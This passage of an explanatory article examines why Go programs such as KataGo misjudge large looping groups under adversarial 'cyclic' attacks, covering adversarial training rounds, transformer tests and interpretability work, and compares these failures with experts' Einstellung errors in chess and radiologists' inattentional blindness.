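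The mistake becomes clear within only two or three moves, so more search corrects it fairly easily. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Tseng and colleagues think that KataGo has to search the area enough to favor the gift but not enough to find its consequences. The trained adversary can strike this balance more precisely than a person can.

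The same adversary never beat KataGo's June 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. But older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the adversary's games when Wu tested them. The older networks seem to have had the same blind spot, but the adversary had learned to lead only the newer ones into positions that exposed it. An adversary's low win rate against a network it wasn't trained to beat is therefore poor evidence that the network judges such positions correctly. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

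### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training added new positions only after somebody had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed up this process by training KataGo and an adversary in turn. They began with KataGo's June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network until it beat the latest adversary, froze it, and then trained the adversary to beat the frozen network.

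During the defence phases, 18% of the victim's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. In preliminary tests, larger shares of adversary games often made the program much weaker at ordinary Go, while smaller shares slowed the defence. Even with the 18% share, the final victim lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits, though it was still far stronger than any person.

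Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It also continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their games stayed in its training data. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries play poor Go apart from their one trick.

Defence took far less compute than attack, with 282 GPU-days for the nine defence phases and 5,114 for the nine attack phases. Stopping a known attack is easy, but each new round depends on finding another attack worth learning from. Three of the later adversaries never became very good, so the victims that trained against them may have learned little.

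The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The victim had never trained against it, so a tenth round would probably have stopped this opponent. The team trained two more adversaries outside those rounds to test whether the earlier rounds had taught the victim anything more general.

One adversary began from the same early copy as the gift adversary and was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim. It won 81% of games when the victim searched with 512 visits. The other adversary began from the finished original adversary and won 91%. Both learned to capture loops. But when the victim searched with 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5% of games, so the nine rounds had given it some protection against unfamiliar attackers when it could search deeply.

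It is hard to know how long that protection would last. Both adversaries had stopped improving, but the original one had also stalled before its sudden breakthrough. The ninth adversary's results show that the victim still had weaknesses at 65,536 visits, whether or not a new adversary could easily find them.

The first of these adversaries exploits a reply that is normally correct. It gets the victim to build a loop containing several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by a one-point gap, and it is usually a safe connection because if the opponent plays on one point in the gap, the defender plays on the other. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. The victim makes the standard reply, which fills its own last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole loop. The victim could have escaped by capturing one of the many loose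 stones that the adversary had left around the loop.

The nine adversaries from the rounds differed mainly in what they put inside the loop. Some used a large group and others a very small one, and two relied on small fights in which the players capture and recapture single stones. The victim needed new training for each adversary, although Tseng and colleagues think a person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

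### A different kind of network

Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo all had the weakness, and all used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network computes a point's values from the points immediately around it, so information about a distant part of a group has to pass through many layers. KataGo also has components that summarise the whole board, but a design that processes the board mostly in small neighbourhoods might still make it hard for the network to recognise that a long chain of stones has closed on itself.

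A vision transformer, by contrast, divides the board into small patches, and every layer can draw directly on information from all of them. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at about 32,000 visits. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. A complicated opening known as the Flying Dagger decided the game it lost. Early versions of KataGo also had trouble with this opening until Wu added positions from it to the training data by hand. The new program had not trained on those positions and developed a similar weakness.

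The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack and found it the easiest of the newer programs to beat this way.

The team also built a position by hand on a small 11×11 board. Black was winning, but over ten trials at 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone so that the loop was no longer closed, the estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7%. Since the two positions are otherwise identical, general weakness or board size can't easily explain the error. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the closed loop correctly.

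The researchers tested the transformer, and a small convolutional network trained for comparison, at different stages of training. As both networks became better at Go, they also lost more often to the original adversary. The transformer reached a somewhat higher playing strength than the convolutional network before it became vulnerable, so its design may help a little. The rise in losses as the networks improved also supports the suspicion that weak networks are safe partly because they make unnecessary defensive moves.

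The table shows the main results from Tseng and colleagues. The adversaries used 600 visits throughout. The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that a new one started from.

| Victim | Visits per move | Type of attack | Adversary's wins | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% | 13% |
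| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic, new adversary | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% | 467% |

The adversary used far more compute than its victim, the transformer, mostly because the transformer's training was so short. The result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the vulnerability, but it doesn't establish how well a transformer with KataGo's full training would resist attack.

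A network that combines both designs has had more encouraging results. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They compared a ten-block version, with three transformer blocks, to a purely convolutional network of ten blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human amateurs on the Go server Tygem. The researchers then had each network play on 30 times from each of 24 positions in the original adversary's games, all with a loop already on the board. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and in 24% against ResTNet.

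That is a large improvement, but only against an old opponent. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, and KataGo's history gives little reason to expect that the figure would stay low against one. They also measured how well each network predicted who would end up owning the stones in question, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, but a network that always predicted 0, meaning undecided, would score exactly 1. ResTNet was presumably right about many loops and confidently wrong about others, so it had not learned to judge them reliably.

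After finding that a transformer fails too, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause of the weakness. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned entirely from human games, and the attack still worked against it most of the time. Loops are rare in human games as well, so a shortage of examples would explain both results, whereas self-play would explain only the first.

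Ju and colleagues found a similar difference with ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome depends on stones far away. Beginners learn early to follow a ladder to its end. The researchers could correctly predict whether the group would escape in 59% of cases from the convolutional network's internal features, and in 80% from ResTNet's. Half the groups in the test escaped, and uncertain predictions counted as wrong. A network can therefore play strong Go while representing a basic long-range pattern poorly, and how well it represents the pattern depends partly on its design.

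KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its update log for 15 September 2026, training with the new networks is fast and healthy, but there are signs that they are not yet as strong as they should be. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in an undated announcement, *Transformers are here*, that the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of them against a newly trained adversary. The older results don't show how well a transformer would do with practice on loop positions, because the earlier transformer had no such practice and the earlier KataGo networks that had it were convolutional.

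### How people learn the same shapes

In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that the repair of KataGo works in practice but leaves the underlying problem unsolved. After training on hand-made examples, the program correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong. But a loop can be large or small, with or without an eye, and two, three or four groups may be racing to capture one another, each with its own number of liberties. Wu thinks the examples will always miss some combination of these features.

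Go Magic published the interview, an edited podcast conversation, on 23 March 2026. Wu may have been speaking well before then, because the interviewer dates the original attack research, which appeared in 2022 and 2023, to "a year or two ago". Wu's description fits the networks of 2024 and may not apply to the transformers that KataGo now uses.

Wu contrasts the program with people, who usually need only a few examples to understand the two-headed dragon, a looping group that lives with two eyes that look false. Tseng and colleagues go further and say that an amateur could defend against all their attacks almost every time. In most cyclic attacks, the player would capture the weak group inside the loop before the opponent could capture the loop. Against the gift attack, the player would only need to avoid offering the gift.

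The evidence for this comparison is much stronger for the programs than for people. Researchers have tested the programs in hundreds of games under known conditions, and the amount of practice can be estimated. KataGo trained on about 870 million new positions between December 2022 and December 2023. If 0.08% of them came from the games that started with loops, it trained on roughly 700,000 such positions, and probably more because the share increased. The evidence about people consists only of experienced players' impressions. No controlled study seems to have measured how many examples a person needs to learn these shapes, or how well the lesson carries over to new ones.

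The impressions are plausible. Wu has seen many players discuss such positions, and the defence that Tseng and colleagues describe is simple. But they already knew where the danger was, and much of the difficulty in a real game would be noticing it. People also have not been tested in a comparable way. Even professionals who have studied races between large groups all their lives can get them wrong, and nobody has searched systematically for the loops that people would still misjudge after a lesson.

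A fairer experiment would teach beginners with a few examples of one kind of loop, then test them under time pressure on the kinds that emerged in later rounds of training. If the beginners handled every kind, Wu's contrast would have solid support. The bamboo joints would be an especially useful test because good players make the losing move there almost automatically. If trained players made that move too, and beginners did not, the programs' failure would look much more like a human one.

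## Why Go networks misjudge groups that form a loop

Whether the programs' failure resembles a human one depends partly on what goes wrong inside the network. David Wu gave the most detailed explanation in an online discussion in 2023. He thinks KataGo counts a group's liberties by a method that works when the group branches like a tree but fails when it closes into a large loop.

### How a running count goes wrong

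In a convolutional network, information about a distant liberty has to travel through many layers. Wu suggests that training could easily produce a network in which every layer passes liberty counts along a group's connected stones. If the stones to the east of a given stone have three liberties between them and the stone itself has one, a count of four moves on to the west. Counts from the west travel east in the same way.

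If a group branches but never forms a loop, only one path connects any two stones, so the network counts each liberty once at each stone and the totals are right. In a loop, a stone's count can travel all the way round and return to that stone, where the network adds the same liberties again.

The following example is only an illustration, not a measurement of KataGo. Take a chain of 20 stones with six liberties in all, each of which touches only one stone. Counts start at zero and move in one direction. At every step, each stone adds its own liberties to the count it receives from the stone before it:

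new count(i) = liberties(i) + old count(i − 1)

In an open chain, the first stone receives no count from another stone. After 20 steps, the last stone's count covers the whole chain and stays at six. In a closed ring, the first stone receives the last stone's count. Every stone has the correct count after 20 steps, but the counting continues.

| Steps | Last stone of the open chain | Every stone of the closed ring |
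|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 6 | 12 |
| 60 | 6 | 18 |
| 80 | 6 | 24 |

The ring will lose a race against a rival group with nine liberties, but a count of 12 liberties for the ring makes it look like the winner.

The number of layers limits how far the error can grow. The KataGo network in the original attack experiments has 40 blocks. In the design Wu published in 2019, each block contains two convolutions, and each convolution carries information one point further. This allows about 80 steps, or four circuits of the ring. Counts that travel in both directions overlap sooner. After 20 steps, each stone would have received nearly every liberty twice, so even a ten-block network could make the mistake.

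### Two concepts that almost always agree

One participant in the discussion argued that liberties are a very clear concept in a game with simple rules, and that a strong program might be expected to learn it properly. Wu replied that two simple concepts fit the data almost equally well. The correct one is the set of empty points next to the group. The other is a running sum, which works roughly like this:

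```
count(stone, previous):
    total = number of empty points next to stone
    for each neighbour in the same group, except previous:
        total = total + count(neighbour, stone)
    return total
```

Wu's version also subtracts something when the same empty point touches the group from several sides. The procedure never turns straight back, which is enough to prevent double counting on a tree, but on a loop it never reaches an end. To count a loop correctly, it would have to keep track of every stone and point it had already counted and skip them.

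The set is the more elegant concept, but the running sum is easier to compute because it needs no such memory. Wu compares the running sum to a common programming mistake, in which code doesn't check where it has already been and so works on trees but fails on loops. The correct method would also be hard for a convolutional network to learn, because the network learns each layer's weights separately and so cannot learn one counting step and repeat it. The extra bookkeeping would take up capacity that the network could use for something else.

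Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape, such rings are extremely common, and counting eyes requires recognising them. Wu estimates that large loops that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

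Even in these rare cases, training does not always penalise the wrong method, because the network can reach the right verdict from a wrong count. Wu, posting earlier as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, pointed out that a large loop is often alive anyway.

The network described in the forum post may also count eyes this way. Counting an eye twice would do more harm than counting a liberty twice, because extra liberties matter only in comparison with nearby groups, while a group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it. A loop with one eye could therefore look completely safe to the network.

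There is some reason to suspect that the network misjudges the loop's eyes, or its strength more broadly, and not just its liberties. KataGo's input marks every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, so the network has to work out only larger numbers. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo often predicted it would win until one move before it lost the loop. During the last few moves, the input must already have shown that the loop was running out of liberties, so a simple miscount doesn't explain why the network's estimate of its chances stayed so high.

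### Breaking the loop

The best evidence that loops matter comes from small edits Wu made to positions that KataGo misjudged. Wu broke the loop at a crosscut, a square of two black and two white stones on opposite diagonals where neither pair is connected. The surrounding group then no longer connected back to itself, but the group inside was still trapped. KataGo's error consistently disappeared, whether most of the loop's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside.

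Another participant had doubted that loops could fully explain the errors, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a surrounded group has liberties inside. Wu answered that this supports the hypothesis, because if the program handles such problems well without a large loop and fails with one, the inside liberties can't be the cause.

Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of boards, one with a loop and one without. In a simple hand-built position, swapping the colours of a few stones broke the loop without changing the score, the best moves, or any group's liberties or chance of survival. In a position from a real game between a person and KataGo, changing one stone was enough to break the loop, and the score changed by at most a point. Many versions of the KataGo network evaluated the two boards in each pair very differently.

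These tests show that the closed loop causes the error, but they don't show how. Any method that goes wrong on loops would produce the same result, whether it counts liberties, counts eyes or does something else. The Go expert on Wang's team also thought that KataGo probably treated a loop missing one stone as complete. This would make sense in ordinary play, where strong players treat stones as connected if the opponent can't separate them, but it would mean that the network relies on something looser than the actual connections between stones.

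KataGo also misjudges large groups that are not loops. Before the cyclic attack, the adversary used a tactic that mostly captured these groups. Even moderate search defeated that tactic, so the tactic may have exploited a different and shallower error. Still, the network has trouble with liberties in more cases than Wu's hypothesis covers.

Wu also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which other teams had trained independently, and all three badly misjudged loops. The flaw is therefore unlikely to be an accident of KataGo's training. But the tests don't show which of the other possible causes is responsible, because all three networks share KataGo's basic design and training method.

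### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for where the error arises by comparing the network's internal values for a position with a closed loop and the same position with the loop broken. Each layer of the network they studied produces 256 channels, which are grids with one number for every point on the board. The channels for the two positions were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of them differed strongly across the entire board.

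The team then kept the position fixed and compared versions of the network from before and after KataGo practiced on loops. The same channels stood out, and practice had changed them in much the same way as breaking the loop did. The table gives the results for the position pairs.

| Position | Change | Difference in the layer 26 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, loop doomed | Closed loop becomes broken | Strong |
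| From a real game, loop doomed | Closed loop becomes broken | Strong |
| Adapted from a game, loop alive | Closed loop becomes nearly closed | Visible but fainter |
| Adapted from the same game, loop already broken | Unrelated change to the latest move | None that stands out |

The last pair shows that the channels do not react to just any small change. But the error probably begins before layer 26. When Wang and colleagues compared nine versions of the network, those trained on loops began to differ clearly from the rest at around layer 21. They conclude that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause, though the problem seems to affect them most.

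A difference that appears late in the network fits Wu's hypothesis, but it doesn't favour liberty counts over other ways of recognising a loop. With two convolutions per block, information can travel roughly 40 points by layer 21, far enough to go round a large loop. Any other method would need information to travel a similar distance.

These channels may not be recording the group's liberties, because they change across the whole board, and a record of one group's liberties should be concentrated on that group. KataGo's whole-board summaries feed back into every point, so the channels might instead reflect a consequence of the error, such as which side seems to be winning. Changing the channels directly and checking whether the evaluation improves would help settle this. Wang and colleagues suggest such interventions but report none.

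### The false-eye rule

In the later Go Magic interview, Wu explained the failure by the players' rule of thumb about diagonal points. If the opponent holds two or more of the four around an eye, the eye is probably false. Here X is Black, O is White and the dot is the empty point in question:

```
X X O
X . X
O X X
```

White holds two diagonal points, which separates the three black stones at the upper left from the three at the lower right. If White fills all the other liberties of the upper-left stones, White can capture them by playing in the middle, so the eye is false, as the rule predicts.

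If the two black chains continue beyond the diagram and meet again at a second point like this one, they form a loop, and each chain has a liberty at both meeting points. A white stone on either point would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because both black chains would still have the other point as a liberty. White can therefore never capture them, which is why the two-headed dragon lives even though both its eyes look false.

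In both this account and the liberty count, the network applies a rule that suits only ordinary groups. The false-eye rule makes a living loop look dead, but the cyclic attack works because KataGo overrates its own loop. Repeated counting explains this more directly because it makes a dying loop look alive. The false-eye rule could still contribute if the group inside the loop has unusual eyes, because underrating that group makes the loop around it look safer.

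Two-headed dragons offer a way to tell the explanations apart. A network that counts the same eyes or liberties repeatedly should judge them alive, which happens to be correct, while one that relies on the false-eye rule should judge them dead. In the forum post, Wu mentions that AlphaZero-style programs often misjudged positions with two-headed dragons, but doesn't say which way they erred.

KataGo's improvement after it practised on loops does not settle the matter either. Wu prepared contrasting versions of the practice positions. Some varied a group's number of liberties and others varied its number of eyes that looked false but were real, so the practice could have corrected either mistake.

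### Is the convolutional design to blame?

Wu said in 2023 that he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, which combines the limits of convolutional networks with a shortage of examples. He said that the details might be wrong and that he had no direct evidence that the network had learned the running sum. At the time, he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

Tseng and colleagues later trained a vision transformer that had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the only cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* who had suspected convolutions conceded the point but noted that the successful attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. Tseng and colleagues describe the attack as a variant with small groups inside the loop and little open space on the board. They also report that it worked well against a convolutional network. But the adversary had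 learned to beat convolutional networks before it trained against the transformer, so this result is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems.

The transformer had just 16 layers, and a much deeper one might still learn to handle loops. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more layers would help, since the transformer lost to the attack even on 13×13 boards, where there is less distance to cover. A transformer can compare two distant stones directly, but whether they belong to the same group depends on all the stones between them. It still has to work out those connections, and it could still learn a shortcut that fails on loops.

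The shortage of examples is the better-supported half of Wu's explanation. KataGo's predictions changed dramatically in many loop positions within two months of its first practice on them, even though the practice made up a tiny share of its training games. Wu infers that such positions had been much rarer before. If KataGo had switched from the running sum to the correct set of points, it should have handled every kind of loop. It continued to lose to new kinds in later attacks, so it probably kept the running sum and learned a growing number of exceptions.

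Wu was more cautious in the later Go Magic interview, saying that people were "not entirely sure" why networks make this mistake.

### Interpretability research since then

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes from its internal activity, could in principle identify the method. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, said in the discussion with Wu that getting a rough idea of why the attack works was probably not very hard. But Du had not looked into it, and a group that had examined a problem related to liberty counting had not got very far.

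*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks KataGo's evaluations down into the effects of particular combinations of stones. It does not examine loops, which would rarely appear in its positions because they come from games KataGo played against itself. Ju and colleagues mapped which parts of the board their network, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, drew on in a game with a loop. For one chosen point, the map highlighted the white stones that survived to the end of the game, although they were scattered across the board. This example shows that the network can link distant stones by whether they will live. But the researchers chose which parts of the network to display, and such a map doesn't show how the network identified the stones as alive.

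More recent work uses better tools but studies chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) splits a network's activity into simpler features and finds the squares on which each is most active. It tests whether a feature matches a chess concept by measuring how often the concept is present when the feature is active and how many instances of the concept the feature picks up. Three chess players also rated how consistent the features were.

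Researchers could test Wu's hypothesis the same way, by looking for a feature that tracks liberty counts in ordinary groups and checking whether it rises too high when a group forms a loop. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for a Go network, so the running sum remains a plausible guess about the mechanism.

### A cheap rule and an expert's rule of thumb

KataGo seems to rely on a quick rule that gives the right answer in nearly all of its training games, and the exceptions are too rare for training to replace the rule. This general explanation has more support than any particular version of it. Human experts also depend on quick rules that are usually right, and some of their systematic errors may arise in the same way.

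How closely the network's error resembles a human one depends on which rule the network has learned. Go players use the false-eye rule themselves, and it can mislead them about two-headed dragons too, so a network that misapplied it would be making a recognisably human mistake. Counting the same liberties repeatedly would be a much stranger mistake, because a person counting around a ring will normally notice when they are back at the first stone. The network would still resemble an expert in applying a shortcut to cases it doesn't suit, but the shortcut would be one that no person uses.

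## Laboratory experiments on the errors of human experts

Psychologists have studied how a well-practised method misleads people since at least 1942, when Abraham Luchins published an experiment with imaginary water jugs. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe one of the problems. Three jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, pour from it into the 21-unit jug, and then fill the smallest jug twice:

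127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins gave people five problems that could all be solved by the same method. Then they had to measure 20 units with jugs that held 23, 49 and 3. The old method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much easier to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of the participants missed the short method on problems like this. When they later met a problem that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the five practice problems.

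This is the Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set. Luchins's participants had practised for only a few minutes, so they were not experts. Later studies tested people with long experience, but usually on tasks slightly different from the ones they knew. For example, when researchers changed the rules of bridge, experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes, although the experts still played the new game better. Bilalić and colleagues, who object that an expert at bridge is not an expert at a game with different rules, tested chess players on ordinary chess.

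### A familiar mate and a shorter one

In their main position, White could force checkmate in two ways. One was a smothered mate, a five-move sequence that young players learn early. White sacrifices the queen to make a black piece block the king's last escape square, then mates with a knight. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Both begin with the same queen check. The smothered mate continues with a knight check, and the shorter mate continues with a queen move that gives no check but threatens mate on two squares.

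The control position differed only in where one black bishop stood, which now guarded a square the knight needed. This ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter one available.

The researchers asked 34 experts to find the shortest win in the position with both mates. The players had unlimited time and described their thoughts aloud. Those who missed the shorter mate then tried the control position, and 24 weaker players tried only the control position. The study's chess rating scale has a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 200.

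| Players | Standard deviations above average | Number | Found the shorter mate with both available | Found it in the control position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
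| Class C | 0 | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

Twenty-three of the 34 experts missed the shorter mate. They could all find it once the familiar one was gone, so they had the necessary knowledge.

International masters facing both mates did about as well as Class A players in the control position. Likewise, masters did about as well as Class B players, and candidate masters about as well as Class C players. The familiar mate lowered the experts' performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. With a gap that large, the stronger player would normally win about 30 games for every loss. The estimate is rough because the groups were small. None of the candidate masters or Class C players succeeded, so comparing them doesn't establish how far the candidate masters' performance fell.

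The effect was weaker in stronger players. Each additional 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the shorter mate by 3.67. All six grandmasters found it, but with so few players the true rate could be as low as 54%. Under the study's statistical model, a typical grandmaster has a 64% chance of finding it.

The distraction here came from expertise, because a player who has never learned the smothered mate can't be misled by it. But less expertise did not help, since the players below candidate master who were shown the position with both mates all missed the shorter one. The cyclic attack seems different, since amateurs can probably defend against it and Go networks became more vulnerable to it as they grew stronger.

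The experts all saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one, but those who failed gave up after a median of 8 or 9 seconds. Those who succeeded needed only 7 to 10 seconds, so Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the successful players did not simply try for longer. But the candidate masters later took two minutes on average to find the same shorter mate in the control position, so stopping early may explain part of their failure. The experiment does not show whether they would have found the shorter mate if someone had made them continue.

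Other experts underestimated the effect. The team showed both mates to 12 players with an average rating of 2,231 and asked how many of their peers would find the shorter one. One player said that no master would miss it. The group expected a success rate of 59% for candidate masters, 74% for masters and 86% for international masters. The actual rates were 0%, 18% and 50%.

### Ordinary positions and a plan with exceptions

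The smothered mate is unusually memorable, so the team repeated the test with five positions closer to normal play. This time they asked 36 other experts only to find the best move within five minutes. Everyone solved the easiest position. On the other four, grandmasters and international masters together succeeded 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Weaker players again matched experts about three standard deviations above them when the familiar move was unavailable.

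The stronger players were more likely to see the best move immediately, in which case the familiar one never distracted them. They were also more likely to find the best move later if they missed it at first. In three of the positions, grandmasters and international masters eventually found it in 11 of the 12 cases where they had initially missed it, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

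A further experiment tested long-term planning instead of short tactics. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in one line of play and showed them three related positions:

- In the basic position, a standard pawn advance is the right plan.
- When a bishop stands on a different square, the advance becomes a mistake, as the specialists knew.
- When a knight has moved as well, the advance works again, even though the bishop is still on the square that normally rules it out.

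All 12 players solved the two familiar positions. Four of the five grandmasters also found the advance in the last position, but the fifth and all seven weaker specialists did not. Most of these eight considered the advance and rejected it. They knew a rule and its usual exception but misjudged a case where the exception did not apply. KataGo's practice on loops may have caused a similar problem.

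### Where the players looked

In the original experiment, players said they were looking for a shorter mate, but their descriptions did not reveal why they failed to find it. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) therefore recorded the eye movements of new groups of candidate masters. One group saw the position with both mates and the other saw the control position.

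Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet later described the method in a review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010). They identified three squares that mattered only for the smothered mate and four that mattered only for the shorter mate. They then calculated how long the players looked at each set during the first 10 seconds, the last 5 seconds and four equal periods in between.

None of the players given a position with both mates found the shorter one. They said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate, and they spent little time looking at the squares needed for the shorter one. Everyone in the control group found the shorter mate. They divided their gaze more evenly at first, then shifted it to the squares needed for that mate shortly before they announced the answer.

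Bilalić and McLeod (2014) report that they showed five players the position with both mates. The players took an average of 37 seconds to decide that the smothered mate was the quickest. When the researchers told them afterwards that a three-move mate had been available, one replied, "No, it is impossible," and insisted that it must have been a different position.

The team's explanation is that recognising a familiar pattern directs attention to whatever fits it. The player then finds more evidence for the first idea and little for any other, while believing they are searching with an open mind. The recordings fit this account well, but they come from very few players and one position. They also show only where the players looked, and a player might look at the same square for several reasons.

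KataGo's search also concentrates on the moves its network initially rates highest. But KataGo's evaluation of the position itself was wrong, whereas the chess players correctly judged that the smothered mate wins and only failed to find a better solution.

### When the familiar move is a blunder

A chess expert who wins in five moves instead of three still wins the game. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested whether experts would also choose a familiar move when it was a serious mistake. The participants were 17 experts, with an average Canadian rating of 2,223, and 17 novices, who were unrated but active club players. Each player had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each position.

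Four of the 12 positions contained a move that seemed to begin a well-known checkmate, but a black piece prevented the mate, and the best move was in another part of the board. The familiar move was still good in one of these positions. In the other three, it was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position. The remaining eight positions were meant to hide the purpose of the study.

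When the familiar move was good, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. The other nine experts found the best move. When the familiar move was a blunder, no expert chose it, and most novices avoided it too.

The eye movements showed the same contrast. Experts first looked at the area of the apparent mate after an average of 0.4 seconds, and novices after 0.7 seconds. Experts and novices who chose the good familiar move kept looking there until the end. The experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere, but often glanced back. Some said afterwards that they had been considering how their chosen move would help the pieces in that area. Sheridan and Reingold therefore caution that time spent looking at the familiar move does not always mean that a player is stuck on it.

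They suggest that a blunder gives players feedback, because players who see that the mate fails have a reason to look for another move, whereas players who find a good move do not. If this holds generally, the Einstellung effect should rarely make an expert lose a won game, and would be much less severe than KataGo's blind spot, which turns winning positions into losses.

The evidence for such a clear boundary is limited. Only 17 experts faced each position, so they might all have avoided a blunder that a fifth of all experts would choose. Two of the eight experts who chose the good familiar move said later that they had not ruled out checkmate, so they had misjudged that move as well as overlooking a better one.

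One of the four harder positions that Bilalić and colleagues used in the earlier work is a counterexample. The familiar move there loses by force, and all the players noticed it first. Three quarters of the grandmasters and international masters found the best move, as did two thirds of the masters but only 13% of the candidate masters. The paper does not report how many of the others chose the losing move, but it presents the position as an example of how dangerous the effect can be.

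The difference may depend on how far ahead a player must look to see the mistake. In Sheridan and Reingold's positions, a defender guards a square that the mate requires, so a short calculation is enough to reject the move. Experts might be more vulnerable when the refutation lies further ahead, which would resemble KataGo's trouble with deeper traps. Nobody has tested this by giving experts familiar blunders with refutations at different depths.

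### Radiologists and the gorilla

Mistakes in radiology can do far more harm. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, in sets of computed tomography (CT) images of the chest. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such experiments by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), reports that 20 of the 24 radiologists did not notice the gorilla. More than half of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

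Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. Experience does not seem to have caused it here, because all 25 people without medical training missed the gorilla too. The radiologists may have been slightly better at noticing it, but Hults and colleagues consider the numbers too small to tell.

Later studies also found that most people miss the gorilla, although none of those in the review closely replicated the experiment. In an online survey, only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray. In a study of 51 chiropractic students, between 10% and 20% noticed each of three gorillas, depending on how clearly it stood out.

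Radiologists might reasonably ignore a gorilla because it has no medical meaning. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) replaced it with abnormalities that radiologists should report. They asked 50 radiologists, half of them still in training, to mark lung nodules in a series of chest scans. The final scan also showed a 9.1-centimetre breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Afterwards, 33 of the 50 (66%) said they had seen no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said they had seen no sign of the swollen nodes.

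The radiologists who missed the mass had practised for about as long as those who saw it and were about as good at finding nodules. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than other radiologists. The true failure rate may be higher than 66%, because the researchers asked directly about breast cancer, and a few of those who answered yes had just said that they noticed nothing unusual or no other medical findings.

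The mass was easy to see for radiologists who were looking for it. Williams and colleagues showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and asked them to tick every abnormality present from a list that included a breast mass. Only one missed it. These radiologists also worked online and had only two scans to examine, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain the drop in the failure rate from 66% to 3%.

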